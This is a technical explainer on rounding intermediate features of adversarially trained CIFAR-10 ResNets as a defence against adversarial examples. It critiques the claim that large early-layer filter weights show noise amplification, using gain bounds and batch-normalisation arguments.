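# Quantising intermediate features as a defence against adaptive adversarial attacks, and why early layers are sensitive

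## Adversarial attacks, convolutional layers and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). A network computes its answer in layers, each of which passes numbers, called features, to the next. One family of defences rounds these features to a coarse set of values. If the disturbance is small enough, rounding removes it, and the later layers receive exactly what they would have received for the unaltered image. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) proposed rounding the features after the early layers of networks already trained on adversarial examples.

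### From pixels to features

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis describe in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016): 32×32 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A network receives each image as three 32×32 grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Such a grid is a channel. A convolutional layer turns the channels it receives into a new set of channels by sliding small arrays of learned weights, called filters, across them. At every position it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. For a 3×3 filter, the formula in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) becomes

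$$H_{i,j,d}=\sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1}\sum_{c}V_{a,b,c,d}\,X_{i+a,\,j+b,\,c}$$

Here $X_{i,j,c}$ is the value at row i and column j of input channel c, V holds the weights, and $H_{i,j,d}$ is the resulting feature in output channel d. The offsets a and b reach one pixel in each direction. Because of the sum over c, each filter spans all the input channels at once. A 3×3 filter therefore has 27 weights on a colour image, and 576 deeper in the network if 64 channels arrive there. The nine-weight "kernels" that Sridhar and colleagues analyse are single-channel slices of such filters.

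Two simpler operations, batch normalisation and an activation function, usually accompany each convolution. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015), subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. After training they are fixed, so batch normalisation simply multiplies each value in a channel by one constant and adds another. The multiplier also scales any disturbance in the channel, so the size of the disturbance at the next layer depends on this multiplier as well as the filter weights. The activation function is most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0).

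Sridhar and colleagues used two residual networks, a type of network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its basic unit contains two 3×3 convolutions and a shortcut that adds the unit's input to their output, so a disturbance can travel both through the convolutions and around them. ResNet-18 has one initial convolution, eight of these units in four groups of two, and a final classification layer. The original version, built for large photographs, starts with a 7×7 filter and a pooling step that shrink the image quickly. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) explains that this discards too much information on CIFAR images. The common remedy is a 3×3 first filter with no pooling, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still uses that version. Sridhar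 and colleagues describe their kernels as 3×3, which is consistent with it.

The other network, WideResNet-28-10, has 28 layers, ten times as many channels in its residual units as the basic design, and 36.5 million parameters. Its units form three groups of four, since the depth is six times the number of units per group plus four (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019). It differs from ResNet-18 in two ways. Normalisation and activation come before each convolution in a unit, so the initial convolution passes on unnormalised sums. Sridhar and colleagues also replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth function (x times the logistic sigmoid of x) that lets small negative values through. They followed Gowal, Qin and colleagues, who found in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) that Swish gave the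 best robustness of the activation functions they tried.

In their rounding experiments, Sridhar and colleagues treated each network as a short chain of blocks, where a block is either the initial convolution or a whole group of residual units. The sizes below follow from the standard CIFAR layouts. The convolution count excludes the 1×1 convolutions that some shortcuts need.

| Network | Block | 3×3 convolutions | Output channels | Grid | Features per image |
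|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | conv0 | 1 | 64 | 32×32 | 65,536 |
| | layer1 | 4 | 64 | 32×32 | 65,536 |
| | layer2 | 4 | 128 | 16×16 | 32,768 |
| | layer3 | 4 | 256 | 8×8 | 16,384 |
| | layer4 | 4 | 512 | 4×4 | 8,192 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | init conv | 1 | 16 | 32×32 | 16,384 |
| | layer[0] | 8 | 160 | 32×32 | 163,840 |
| | layer[1] | 8 | 320 | 16×16 | 81,920 |
| | layer[2] | 8 | 640 | 8×8 | 40,960 |

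When Sridhar and colleagues describe quantising after "the second layer" of WideResNet-28-10, they mean after layer[0]. The block names are misleading because the image has already passed through nine 3×3 convolutions by that point.

### Attacks within a per-pixel limit

An attacker who may repaint the whole image can fool any classifier, so researchers fix a limit in advance. The most common is the L-infinity limit, which caps the largest change to any single colour value of any pixel:

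$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le \delta/255$$

Here x is the original image with values between 0 and 1, x′ is the altered image, and δ is the attack strength, measured in steps on the 0 to 255 whole-number scale that ordinary image files use for colour values. The attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each by up to δ steps. The usual setting is δ = 8, about 3% of the range. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls this setting a popular test case and describes a robust CIFAR-10 classifier as an open problem.

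The choice of 8/255 is a convention, and its justification is weaker than it looks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier has no reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of the image file, which is 1/255. A change of 8/255 is eight times that, and although it is usually hard to see, it can still damage the content of a small image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on the attacked images that its best network got wrong, and people also misclassified many of them. Perfect accuracy at 8/255 is therefore probably impossible for any defence.

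Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes to the weighted sum. Suppose a filter has n weights of average size m, and the attacker moves every input by the permitted δ/255 in the direction of its weight's sign. All the contributions then add up, and the feature shifts by n·m·δ/255. For a first-layer filter with 27 weights and δ = 8, the shift is about 0.85m, although each input has moved by only about 0.03. Random noise of the same size shifts the feature much less, because its contributions tend to cancel. A defence that copes with random noise may therefore fail against an attack of equal size.

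In a deep network the attacker finds the harmful direction from the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of the full permitted size along the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{i+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left[\nabla_{x^i}\,l(f_\theta(x^i),y)\right]\right)$$

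In this update, $x^i$ is the image after i steps, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, y is the correct class, and l is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient ∇ measures how the loss changes with each input value. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step size α. S(x) is the set of images within the limit around the original x, and the projection Π moves any value outside this limit to the nearest permitted one. $x^0$ is a random image in S(x).

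For example, suppose a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can change by at most δ = 8, in steps of 2. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. "PGD-20" means 20 such steps.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the case for PGD as a standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This argument assumes that the gradient is informative. The gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, and an attack on a network that rounds its features has to get around this.

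### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry and colleagues wrote its objective as a minimum over a maximum. In the notation that Sridhar and colleagues use, it reads

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} l(f_\theta(x'),y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted image x′. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over images x and labels y from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimisation is the search for weights θ that make the average small. Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so PGD is used to approximate it. For each batch, the training program runs PGD on the images against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues used seven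 PGD steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which makes a training update take roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The limit on this inner attack is the training strength, ε, also in units of 1/255. It need not equal δ, the strength of the attack at test time. Sridhar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at every whole value of ε from 1 to 12 and WideResNet-28-10 at the even values, scaling the PGD step in proportion to ε, and attacked the trained networks at a range of δ. They call an attack seen if δ is at most ε and unseen if δ is larger. For a network trained at ε = 4, an attack at δ = 2 is seen and one at δ = 8 is unseen. "Unseen" refers here only to the size of the change, though in other papers it can also mean a different kind of attack, such as one with a limit other than L-infinity.

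Results include both clean accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with no attack, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because robust accuracy depends heavily on it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 8, reached 87.3% clean accuracy. At δ = 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Even accuracy under twenty steps can overstate a defence's robustness. Gowal and colleagues report an extreme case in which the accuracy of a large network trained with a variant of the method fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

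Plain adversarial training of a WideResNet-28-10 gave Gowal and colleagues 84.85% clean and 50.80% robust accuracy under that stronger set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests at δ = 8 with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. The models average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust. The paper also found that their clean accuracy is, on average, 7.59 points below that of normally trained networks with the same or a similar architecture. A rounding step that added a point or two of robust accuracy with little further loss of clean accuracy would be a modest but real gain, provided it survived attacks designed against it.

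### The proposal to round early features

Sridhar and colleagues claim that rounding intermediate features in their adversarially trained networks, particularly those after the first or second layer, raises robust accuracy against both seen and unseen attacks, including attacks designed to account for the rounding. They also claim that the convolution filters of the first two layers are mainly responsible for amplifying disturbances as they pass through the network. The abstract says that these layers "may be solely responsible", while the body of the paper says "primarily".

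They present the second claim as agreeing with the first, but the link is less direct than it seems. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) had already observed in *Defensive Quantization* that rounding removes a disturbance only while it is small, and that a disturbance that grows as it passes through the network can push a feature into a different rounding interval. If the first layers amplify strongly, the disturbance is already larger when it reaches a quantiser placed just after them. Whether rounding there helps depends on how large the disturbance is at that point relative to the spacing of the rounded values.

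## Building the quantiser and working out what it removes

The quantiser that Sridhar and colleagues place after a block is one line of arithmetic, which they apply to every feature separately:

$$Q(x)=\frac{\lfloor \beta x\rfloor}{\beta}$$

The half-brackets stand for the floor, the largest whole number not above βx. The function multiplies a feature by β, rounds down to a whole number, and divides by β. Every output is a multiple of 1/β, which is the step between levels. At β = 8, the value used for the paper's main results, the step is 0.125.

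| Feature x | 8x | Floor | Q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.36 | 2.88 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.38 | 3.04 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 1.90 | 15.2 | 15 | 1.875 |
| −0.05 | −0.4 | −1 | −0.125 |

Rounding maps the features 0.30 and 0.36 to the same value but puts 0.36 and 0.38 a whole step apart, although they are closer together, because the boundary at 0.375 lies between them. How much rounding helps therefore depends on how many features lie well away from a boundary.

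### Bits, clipping and zeros

Engineers usually describe a quantiser by its number of bits, where n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ levels. At β = 8, features from 0 up to (but not including) 4 take 4 × 8 = 32 levels, which is 5 bits. But the scaled floor has no top level, and a feature of 10 lands on level 80, so β sets the spacing between levels but not the number of bits.

Quantisers for low-precision hardware instead fix the number of bits and clip features, replacing any value above a ceiling with the ceiling. Lin and colleagues used an activation function called ReLU6, which clips features to the range from 0 to 6. With 3 bits, their quantiser has eight levels in that range, about 0.86 apart if both ends are levels, so it is roughly seven times coarser than one with β = 8. Clipping also removes some disturbances by itself, since 6.3 and 6.9 both become 6, but it erases genuine differences between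 large features in the same way.

The floor is also not quite what most people mean by rounding. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied a defence that rounds the pixels of the image to the nearest of k levels between 0 and 1:

$$T(x)=\frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x+0.5\rfloor}{k-1}$$

Here k − 1 corresponds to β, and the added 0.5 turns the floor into rounding to the nearest level. Rounding to the nearest level moves values up about as often as down, whereas the floor alone only moves them down. If features are spread evenly between levels, the floor lowers them by half a step on average, which is 0.0625 at β = 8.

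This downward shift affects clean and attacked images alike, so it cancels in a comparison of the two. It still reaches the next layer, whose weights were trained on unshifted features. If a filter's weights sum to s, its output drops by about 0.0625s, and batch normalisation does not correct this because its means are fixed after training. Adding half a step back after the floor, as the quantiser in *Time for dithering* (2016) does, removes the average shift but turns an exact zero into 0.0625.

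That matters in a ReLU network, where exact zeros are common. The scaled floor leaves a zero at zero, and the feature must rise by a full step before the quantiser's output changes, compared with half a step under rounding to nearest. The weighted sum behind a zero is also usually negative, so it must rise to zero before the feature changes at all. The floor is therefore the better choice for zeros, which are the only place where features in a ReLU network reliably cluster away from a boundary.

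WideResNet-28-10 lacks this advantage. Its residual units end in an addition with no activation function after it, so the features leaving a block can be positive or negative and are rarely exactly zero. Zero is therefore an ordinary quantisation boundary, with 0.01 going to 0 and −0.01 going to −0.125. The same would be true of ResNet-18's conv0 if the quantiser came straight after the convolution, before normalisation and ReLU. It is unclear from the block's name whether it does.

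### What happens to a change smaller than the step

Suppose an attack changes a feature by d, where |d| is smaller than the step 1/β. Either the feature stays between the same two boundaries and the output does not change, or it crosses one boundary and the output changes by 1/β.

Take a positive d, and let r be the distance from the feature up to the next boundary. The feature crosses if r is at most d. If features fall evenly between boundaries, r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/β, so the chance of crossing is d divided by 1/β, or βd. A negative d gives the same result with the boundary below. Hence

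$$P(\text{crossing})=\beta|d|$$

$$\mathbb{E}\,|Q(x+d)-Q(x)|=\beta|d|\cdot\frac1\beta=|d|$$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(Q(x+d)-Q(x)\big)^2=\beta|d|\cdot\frac1{\beta^2}=\frac{|d|}{\beta}$$

Rounding therefore leaves the average absolute change unchanged, but it increases the average squared change from d² to |d|/β, a factor of 1/(β|d|).

With β = 8 and d = 0.025, a feature has a 20% chance of crossing a quantisation boundary. If it crosses, the disturbance grows fivefold to 0.125; otherwise it vanishes. The mean absolute change is still 0.025, but the mean squared change rises fivefold, from 0.000625 to 0.003125. A disturbance of 0.025 is plausible for the first layer because it is roughly the worst-case shift at δ = 8 for a filter whose weights average 0.03 in size, before normalisation rescales it.

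The result for the absolute change is well known in signal processing. *Time for dithering* gives it for changes of any size. If one adds the same random offset, drawn uniformly over one step, to two numbers and then takes the floor of each, the expected difference between the results equals the original difference. In signal processing an engineer adds the offset on purpose, whereas here the spread of features over many images and positions has to supply it. Jacques (2013), in *A Quantized Johnson Lindenstrauss Lemma*, connects the floor function with Buffon's needle, the problem of finding the chance that a needle thrown on a boarded floor lands across a joint. For a short needle, the chance is proportional to its length. The clean and attacked values of a feature are like the two ends of the needle, and the boundaries are like the joints.

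For changes larger than a step the squared result needs one more term. If f is the fractional part of β|d|, the expected squared change is

$$d^2+\frac{f(1-f)}{\beta^2}$$

This is never below d², so evenly spread features gain nothing from rounding at any strength of attack. The excess over d², as a fraction of d², shrinks quickly as the change grows, and is about 4% at β = 8 and d = 0.30.

The fivefold increase for small changes matters less than it seems to, because the next layer adds many features together. In the example, each rounded change equals 0.025 plus an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose a filter deeper in the network has 576 weights of equal size m, and the attack has moved all its inputs by 0.025 in the harmful direction. Without rounding, the output shifts by 576 × 0.025m = 14.4m. Rounding leaves the average shift the same and, if the errors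 are independent of one another, adds noise with a standard deviation of only about √576 × 0.05m = 1.2m. The coordinated part of the attack is therefore almost unchanged.

### Rounding works when features cluster

That calculation rests on the assumption that features fall evenly between boundaries. If instead every feature were further than |d| from the nearest boundary, rounding would remove the disturbance completely. Chen and colleagues call this condition separability, and their theory makes it exact for image pixels.

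In Chen and colleagues' idealised model, every pixel has one of a few true colours plus some noise. The true colours are at least Γ apart, and the noise is at most Γ/8. A simple algorithm uses the most frequent colours in the training images as codes, the values to which pixels are rounded. Each code lies within a small distance ν of a true colour, where 16ν is less than Γ. They show that an attack of up to 5ν cannot then change any pixel's code. The noise shifts a pixel from its true colour by at most 2Γ/16, the attack shifts it by less than 5Γ/16, and the code is less than Γ/16 from the true colour. These add up to less than Γ/2, so the pixel is still closer to its own code than to any other. The classifier then only has to tolerate errors of size ν in the codes, instead of an attack of 5ν.

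The same reasoning gives a check that needs no model of the data. If an attack can move a pixel by at most a given amount, it can increase the pixel's distance from its present code by at most that amount and reduce its distance from another code by at most the same amount. The attack therefore can't reach a code that is further from the pixel than the present code by more than twice the limit. Listing the reachable codes for every pixel gives all the rounded images an attacker could produce. If the network classifies every one of them correctly, no attack within the limit can succeed.

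MNIST, a set of 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits, is close to the ideal case because nearly all its pixels are black or almost white. With two codes and a limit of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues certified 96.43% of the 10,000 test images in this way. At 0.3 they certified only 4.31%, mostly because there were too many reachable images to check. On the median image, an attacker could change the code of about 47 of the 784 pixels.

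By contrast, CIFAR-10's training images contain about four million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues found no visible gaps between them. They estimated that, with 300 codes, an attacker could reach about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded images from the median picture. They also tested whether better-placed codes would help, since evenly spaced levels can erase the difference between classes. For example, if one class of one-pixel images lies near 0.6 and another near 1, rounding to 0 or 1 makes them indistinguishable. But CIFAR-10's colours have no large gaps in which to place the rounding boundaries, and codes fitted to them gave an adversarially trained network 46.90% robust accuracy at δ = 8, against 45.50% with no rounding.

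Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, are more hopeful about rounding whole patches of pixels together. They argue that patches have more structure than single colours, so the centres of their clusters move less under attack. Chen and colleagues expected their objections to extend to patches. Even if Dong and Mao are right, the scaled floor would not benefit much. A convolutional feature does summarise a patch, but the scaled floor rounds each feature separately, at multiples of 1/β, regardless of where the features lie. And because Sridhar and colleagues add the quantiser after training, training does not push features away from those boundaries. Apart from the zeros after ReLU, there is little reason to expect clusters that suit the boundaries.

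### Attackers can aim for boundaries

An attacker who knows the quantiser can concentrate on the features closest to a rounding boundary. In the example with β = 8, a fifth of the features lie within 0.025 of the boundary in the harmful direction. They are 0.0125 away from it on average, and each changes by 0.125 when it crosses. Moving only these features, and only as far as necessary, produces the same total change after rounding as moving every feature by 0.025, with a tenth of the total movement.

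This is an upper limit on the attacker's advantage. Someone who attacks rounded pixels can set each pixel separately, but the 65,536 features after the first convolution of ResNet-18 all depend on the same 3,072 colour values. Pushing one feature over its boundary therefore moves many others, some in directions that don't help the attacker. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the advantage remains. Adding a random offset before the floor, new for each image and unknown to the attacker, would make it hard to target the boundaries, but it would also guarantee the even spread under which rounding removes nothing on average.

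### A measurement after the first layer

Lin and colleagues measured directly what rounding does to early features. They took 128 CIFAR-10 test images, made attacked versions at strengths from 1 to 8, and recorded the features after the first convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU6 of a trained Wide ResNet. Writing A for the clean features and $A^{adv}$ for the attacked ones, they computed the normalised distance

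$$D(A,A^{adv})=\frac{\|A-A^{adv}\|_2}{\|A\|_2}$$

where the double bars with a 2 mean the square root of the sum of squares. They then rounded both sets of features to 3 bits and computed the distance again. Rounding reduced the distance for weak attacks and increased it once the strength rose above about 3.

If the features were evenly spread, rounding would enlarge the squared change at every attack strength, and by the largest factor for the weakest attacks. Lin and colleagues instead found a reduction for weak attacks, which suggests that many features were away from the rounding boundaries, as the zeros after ReLU6 certainly would be. Clustering would also explain why the effect reverses for stronger attacks. Suppose that at β = 8 a group of features all lie 0.05 below a boundary. Rounding would remove an increase of 0.04 entirely, but an increase of 0.06 would carry them all across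 the boundary and become 0.125. Part of the effect may come from the denominator, however, because coarse rounding also changes the overall size of the clean features.

The threshold of 3 does not apply to the networks of Sridhar and colleagues, because it comes from a network without adversarial training and a much coarser quantiser. It is also not certain which network this was, because the paper's text describes a Wide ResNet but the plot's caption names VGG-16, an older design without shortcuts.

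### Choosing β

A smaller β widens the intervals, so fewer features cross a boundary. However, each crossing changes the quantised value more, and the network loses more of the original information. For evenly spread features, the error from the floor function has a standard deviation of 1/(β√12) around its average. The table gives the formulas' results for a change of 0.025.

| β | Step | Chance of crossing | Increase in mean squared change | Standard deviation of the floor's error |
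|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 10% | 10 times | 0.072 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 20% | 5 times | 0.036 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 30% | 3.3 times | 0.024 |

The mean absolute change is 0.025 in every row. A coarser quantiser is therefore useful only if its wider intervals contain clusters that a finer one would split. Sridhar and colleagues tried values from 4 to 12, and 4 generally changed accuracy the most relative to the unrounded network, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

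Experiments with rounded pixels show how much the trade-off depends on the network that follows the quantiser. Chen and colleagues quantised CIFAR-10 images to different numbers of levels per colour channel and tested two networks that they had not retrained on rounded images. They attacked the normally trained network at δ = 2 and the adversarially trained one at δ = 8.

| Levels | Normal training: clean | Normal training: attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked |
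|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 74.59% | 34.30% |
| 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 86.51% | 46.80% |
| 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% | 87.09% | 47.11% |
| 32 | 94.40% | 4.51% | 87.20% | 47.20% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | 87.25% | 45.50% |

For the normally trained network, using fewer levels increases robustness but sharply reduces clean accuracy. Dong and Mao report a similar pattern for a defence that adds random noise to an image and then reduces it to k colours. Increasing k from 10 to 25 raised clean accuracy from 82.64% to 86.34% but lowered accuracy at δ = 8 from 19.77% to 2.16%.

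The adversarially trained network behaves differently, and it is the closer comparison for Sridhar and colleagues. Using two levels damages both kinds of accuracy, but from 8 upwards the number of levels hardly matters. Robustness also tended to improve with more codes in a related experiment with fitted codes, where Chen and colleagues suggested that adversarial training leaves images further from the points where the network changes its answer. If so, extra levels preserve information without helping the attacker much. The best setting gains 1.7 points of robust accuracy over no rounding, but some of this small gain may reflect a less effective attack. Chen and colleagues attacked the unrounded network with ordinary PGD and the rounded ones with BPDA, which runs the real quantiser forwards and substitutes a smooth function when it computes gradients.

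The effect of a given β on features depends on their scale. Pixels always run from 0 to 1, but the spread of features depends on the weights and on the multipliers in batch normalisation. In a plain chain of layers, doubling every feature at some point and halving the weights that receive them would leave the network's answers unchanged. A quantiser with β = 8 at that point would then act like one with β = 16. Sridhar and colleagues used the same β after every block, so differences in accuracy between blocks may come from the quantiser's position or from how coarse it is relative to the features there.

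## Choosing the layer from filter weights: do early filters amplify noise?

Attacking the network with a quantiser at each possible position takes a lot of computation, while inspecting filter weights takes almost none. Sridhar and colleagues used the weights to explain why the early layers deserve special attention. They found that the filters of the first two layers have by far the largest weights, and concluded that these layers amplify noise the most. The weights they compared cannot show this, and in direct measurements on other networks, the largest growth mostly occurs in much later layers.

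### The argument from the largest weight

The argument starts with a single 3×3 kernel, whose nine weights $w_i$ multiply nine inputs $v_i$ to give the output $\sum_i w_iv_i$. Sridhar and colleagues take the kernel's largest absolute weight as its gain. A layer's gain, or Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. The gain depends on the norm used to measure the change, which here is again L-infinity.

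For each convolution, they compute the average and maximum of this number over all kernels. In both ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, the averages for the first two convolutions are far higher than the rest, and the maxima show a similar gap. They base their claim about amplification on these gaps. The paper only plots the values, and the caption to the plot of averages calls them maxima.

In ResNet-18 the maxima for the first two layers rise steadily with the training strength ε, but in WideResNet-28-10 they do not. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that wide networks may be more robust because they implicitly restrain their first two layers. Comparing these two networks gives only weak evidence for this, because they also differ in depth, activation function and the placement of normalisation. The first layer of WideResNet-28-10 is also narrower, with 16 output channels against 64 in ResNet-18.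 Its maximum therefore covers 48 kernels instead of 192, and a maximum over fewer kernels tends to be smaller.

The rise in ResNet-18 also poses a problem for the argument. Without rounding, the network's accuracy at δ = 8 climbs from 19.37% when ε = 2 to 52.53% when ε = 12. If the largest weight measured amplification, adversarial training would be making the network far more robust while making its early layers amplify more. This is possible, since later layers could compensate, but it is a reason to check what the largest weight measures.

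### The sum of the weights sets the gain

Sridhar and colleagues derive their gain from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a weighted sum using the square root of the sum of squared weights. It does not yield the largest weight. For an L-infinity limit the right tool is Hölder's inequality:

$$\Big|\sum_i w_iv_i\Big|\le\Big(\sum_i|w_i|\Big)\max_i|v_i|$$

$v_i$ is the change in input $i$. The sign-following attack described by Goodfellow and colleagues reaches this bound, so the gain is the sum of the absolute weights. For example, a kernel of nine weights of 0.1 has a gain of 0.9, while a kernel with 0.5 in the centre and zeros elsewhere has a gain of only 0.5, despite its larger maximum weight. The largest weight would be the right constant if the attacker had a fixed total change to divide among the inputs, because it would then be best to apply all of it to one input.

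A feature also adds up kernels from every input channel. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, derive the gain of a whole convolutional layer. In the notation used earlier for a convolution, it is

$$G=\max_d\sum_{a,b,c}|V_{a,b,c,d}|$$

The sum covers every position in the filter and every input channel c, and the maximum is over output channels d. *MaxGain* (2018) gives the equivalent rule for a matrix, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

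A filter with many small weights can have a higher gain than one with a few large weights. A first-layer filter with 27 weights of size 0.3 has a gain of 8.1. A filter in ResNet-18's last block with 4,608 weights of size 0.01 has a gain of 46, and its weights would need an average size of only 0.0018 to match the first-layer filter.

This mismatch exists before training begins. Common initialisation schemes give a filter smaller weights when it has more inputs, so that features stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. One scheme draws the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2/n), where n is the number of weights per output. The absolute values of a filter's weights then add up to about 1.13√n on average. For ResNet-18 this gives the following values (the first convolution in each of the last three blocks has half the inputs shown).

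| Block | Input channels | Weights per output | Starting standard deviation | Typical starting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv0 | 3 | 27 | 0.272 | 5.9 |
| layer1 | 64 | 576 | 0.059 | 27 |
| layer2 | 128 | 1,152 | 0.042 | 38 |
| layer3 | 256 | 2,304 | 0.029 | 54 |
| layer4 | 512 | 4,608 | 0.021 | 77 |

An untrained ResNet-18 would therefore have its largest weights in the first layer and its largest gains in the last block. Initialisation could explain the first layer's place in the plots, but not the second layer's, since the second convolution starts with weights of the same size as the next four. In WideResNet-28-10, initialisation might explain both, because the second convolution receives only 16 channels. Its weights start with a standard deviation of 0.118, compared with 0.037 for the next convolution, which receives 160 channels.

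The sum of absolute weights is also biased, but towards deep layers. To reach a gain of 46, an attacker would have to move 4,608 deep features by the maximum amount simultaneously, each in the right direction, even though they all depend on the same small image. In the first layer, the attacker sets the inputs directly and can reach the bound for any chosen feature. The corrected gains are therefore enough to reject the ranking by largest weight, but not to prove that the last block amplifies most.

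### Batch normalisation cancels the scale

Suppose someone multiplies every weight in ResNet-18's conv0 by ten and lets batch normalisation update its stored statistics. The standard deviation of each output channel also grows tenfold, normalisation divides by it, and the rest of the network receives almost exactly what it received before. The largest weight has grown tenfold and nothing else has changed. To compare layers, one has to combine the weights with the multiplier that normalisation applies:

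$$G_{\text{norm}}=\max_d\frac{|\gamma_d|}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2+\eta}}\sum_{a,b,c}|V_{a,b,c,d}|$$

Here $\gamma_d$ is the learned scale for output channel d, $\sigma_d^2$ is the channel's stored variance, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that normalisation multiplies a change by a large factor only when the feature's variance is small. Whether a filter amplifies noise depends on how strongly it responds to the worst permitted change compared with its response to ordinary images.

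Two kernels with weights of the same size can have very different gains after normalisation. In a grey image where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal and pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a kernel of nine weights of +0.1 gives outputs with a standard deviation of 0.225. With γ = 1, its gain of 0.9 becomes 0.9/0.225 = 4 after normalisation. If four of the weights are made negative in a checkerboard pattern, the positive and negative contributions almost cancel on nearly flat patches, and the standard deviation of the outputs falls to about 0.025. The gain before normalisation is still 0.9, but after normalisation it is about 36, even though the largest weight in both kernels is 0.1.

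The first two convolutions of both networks pass through a normalisation step before the next convolution, so this objection applies to exactly the layers that stand out in the plots. It does not apply to the second convolution in each unit of WideResNet-28-10, whose output is added to the shortcut before it is normalised. The overall scale of weights followed directly by normalisation has no effect on the network's answers, so it depends largely on the starting values, the learning rate and weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Gouk and colleagues cite earlier work which found that weight decay does not regularise batch-normalised networks and only changes their effective learning rate. The large weights in ResNet-18's second convolution may therefore be a by-product of training, unrelated to robustness.

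### From gains to measured growth

Correct gains for single layers do not tell us how much a disturbance grows across several. Their product is only an upper bound, because the change that one layer enlarges most is rarely the one that the next layer enlarges most. For a residual unit with an identity shortcut, Gouk and colleagues add one to the product for the shortcut, so two convolutions with gains of 6 and 27 give a bound of 163. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that a network's gain can grow exponentially with depth. The bounds can be very loose. In one example from *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), the product of the layers' gains was 997.5 and a tighter bound was 406.7, but the largest value measured on actual images was 27.9.

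Even when the bounds are computed correctly, the first layer does not always have the highest one. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* calculated bounds for AlexNet, an early network for large photographs, measuring changes by the square root of the sum of squares. The first convolution had a bound of 2.75, the lowest of all eight layers, while the other four convolutions ranged from 7 to 11. These figures do not transfer to ResNet-18, because AlexNet's first layer uses 11×11 filters that move four pixels at a time and the network had no adversarial training. According to the paper, a large bound also does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one rules them out.

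Comparing the features of a clean image and its attacked version at each stage of the network measures growth directly and avoids these problems. Rothauge, Hu and colleagues did this in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) for residual networks with 56 and 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10, using one-step attacks and random noise of the same size. Both disturbances mostly grew through the first two of the network's three stages, and the attack disturbance grew faster. In the third stage, the random noise shrank, while the attack disturbance rose sharply near the end.

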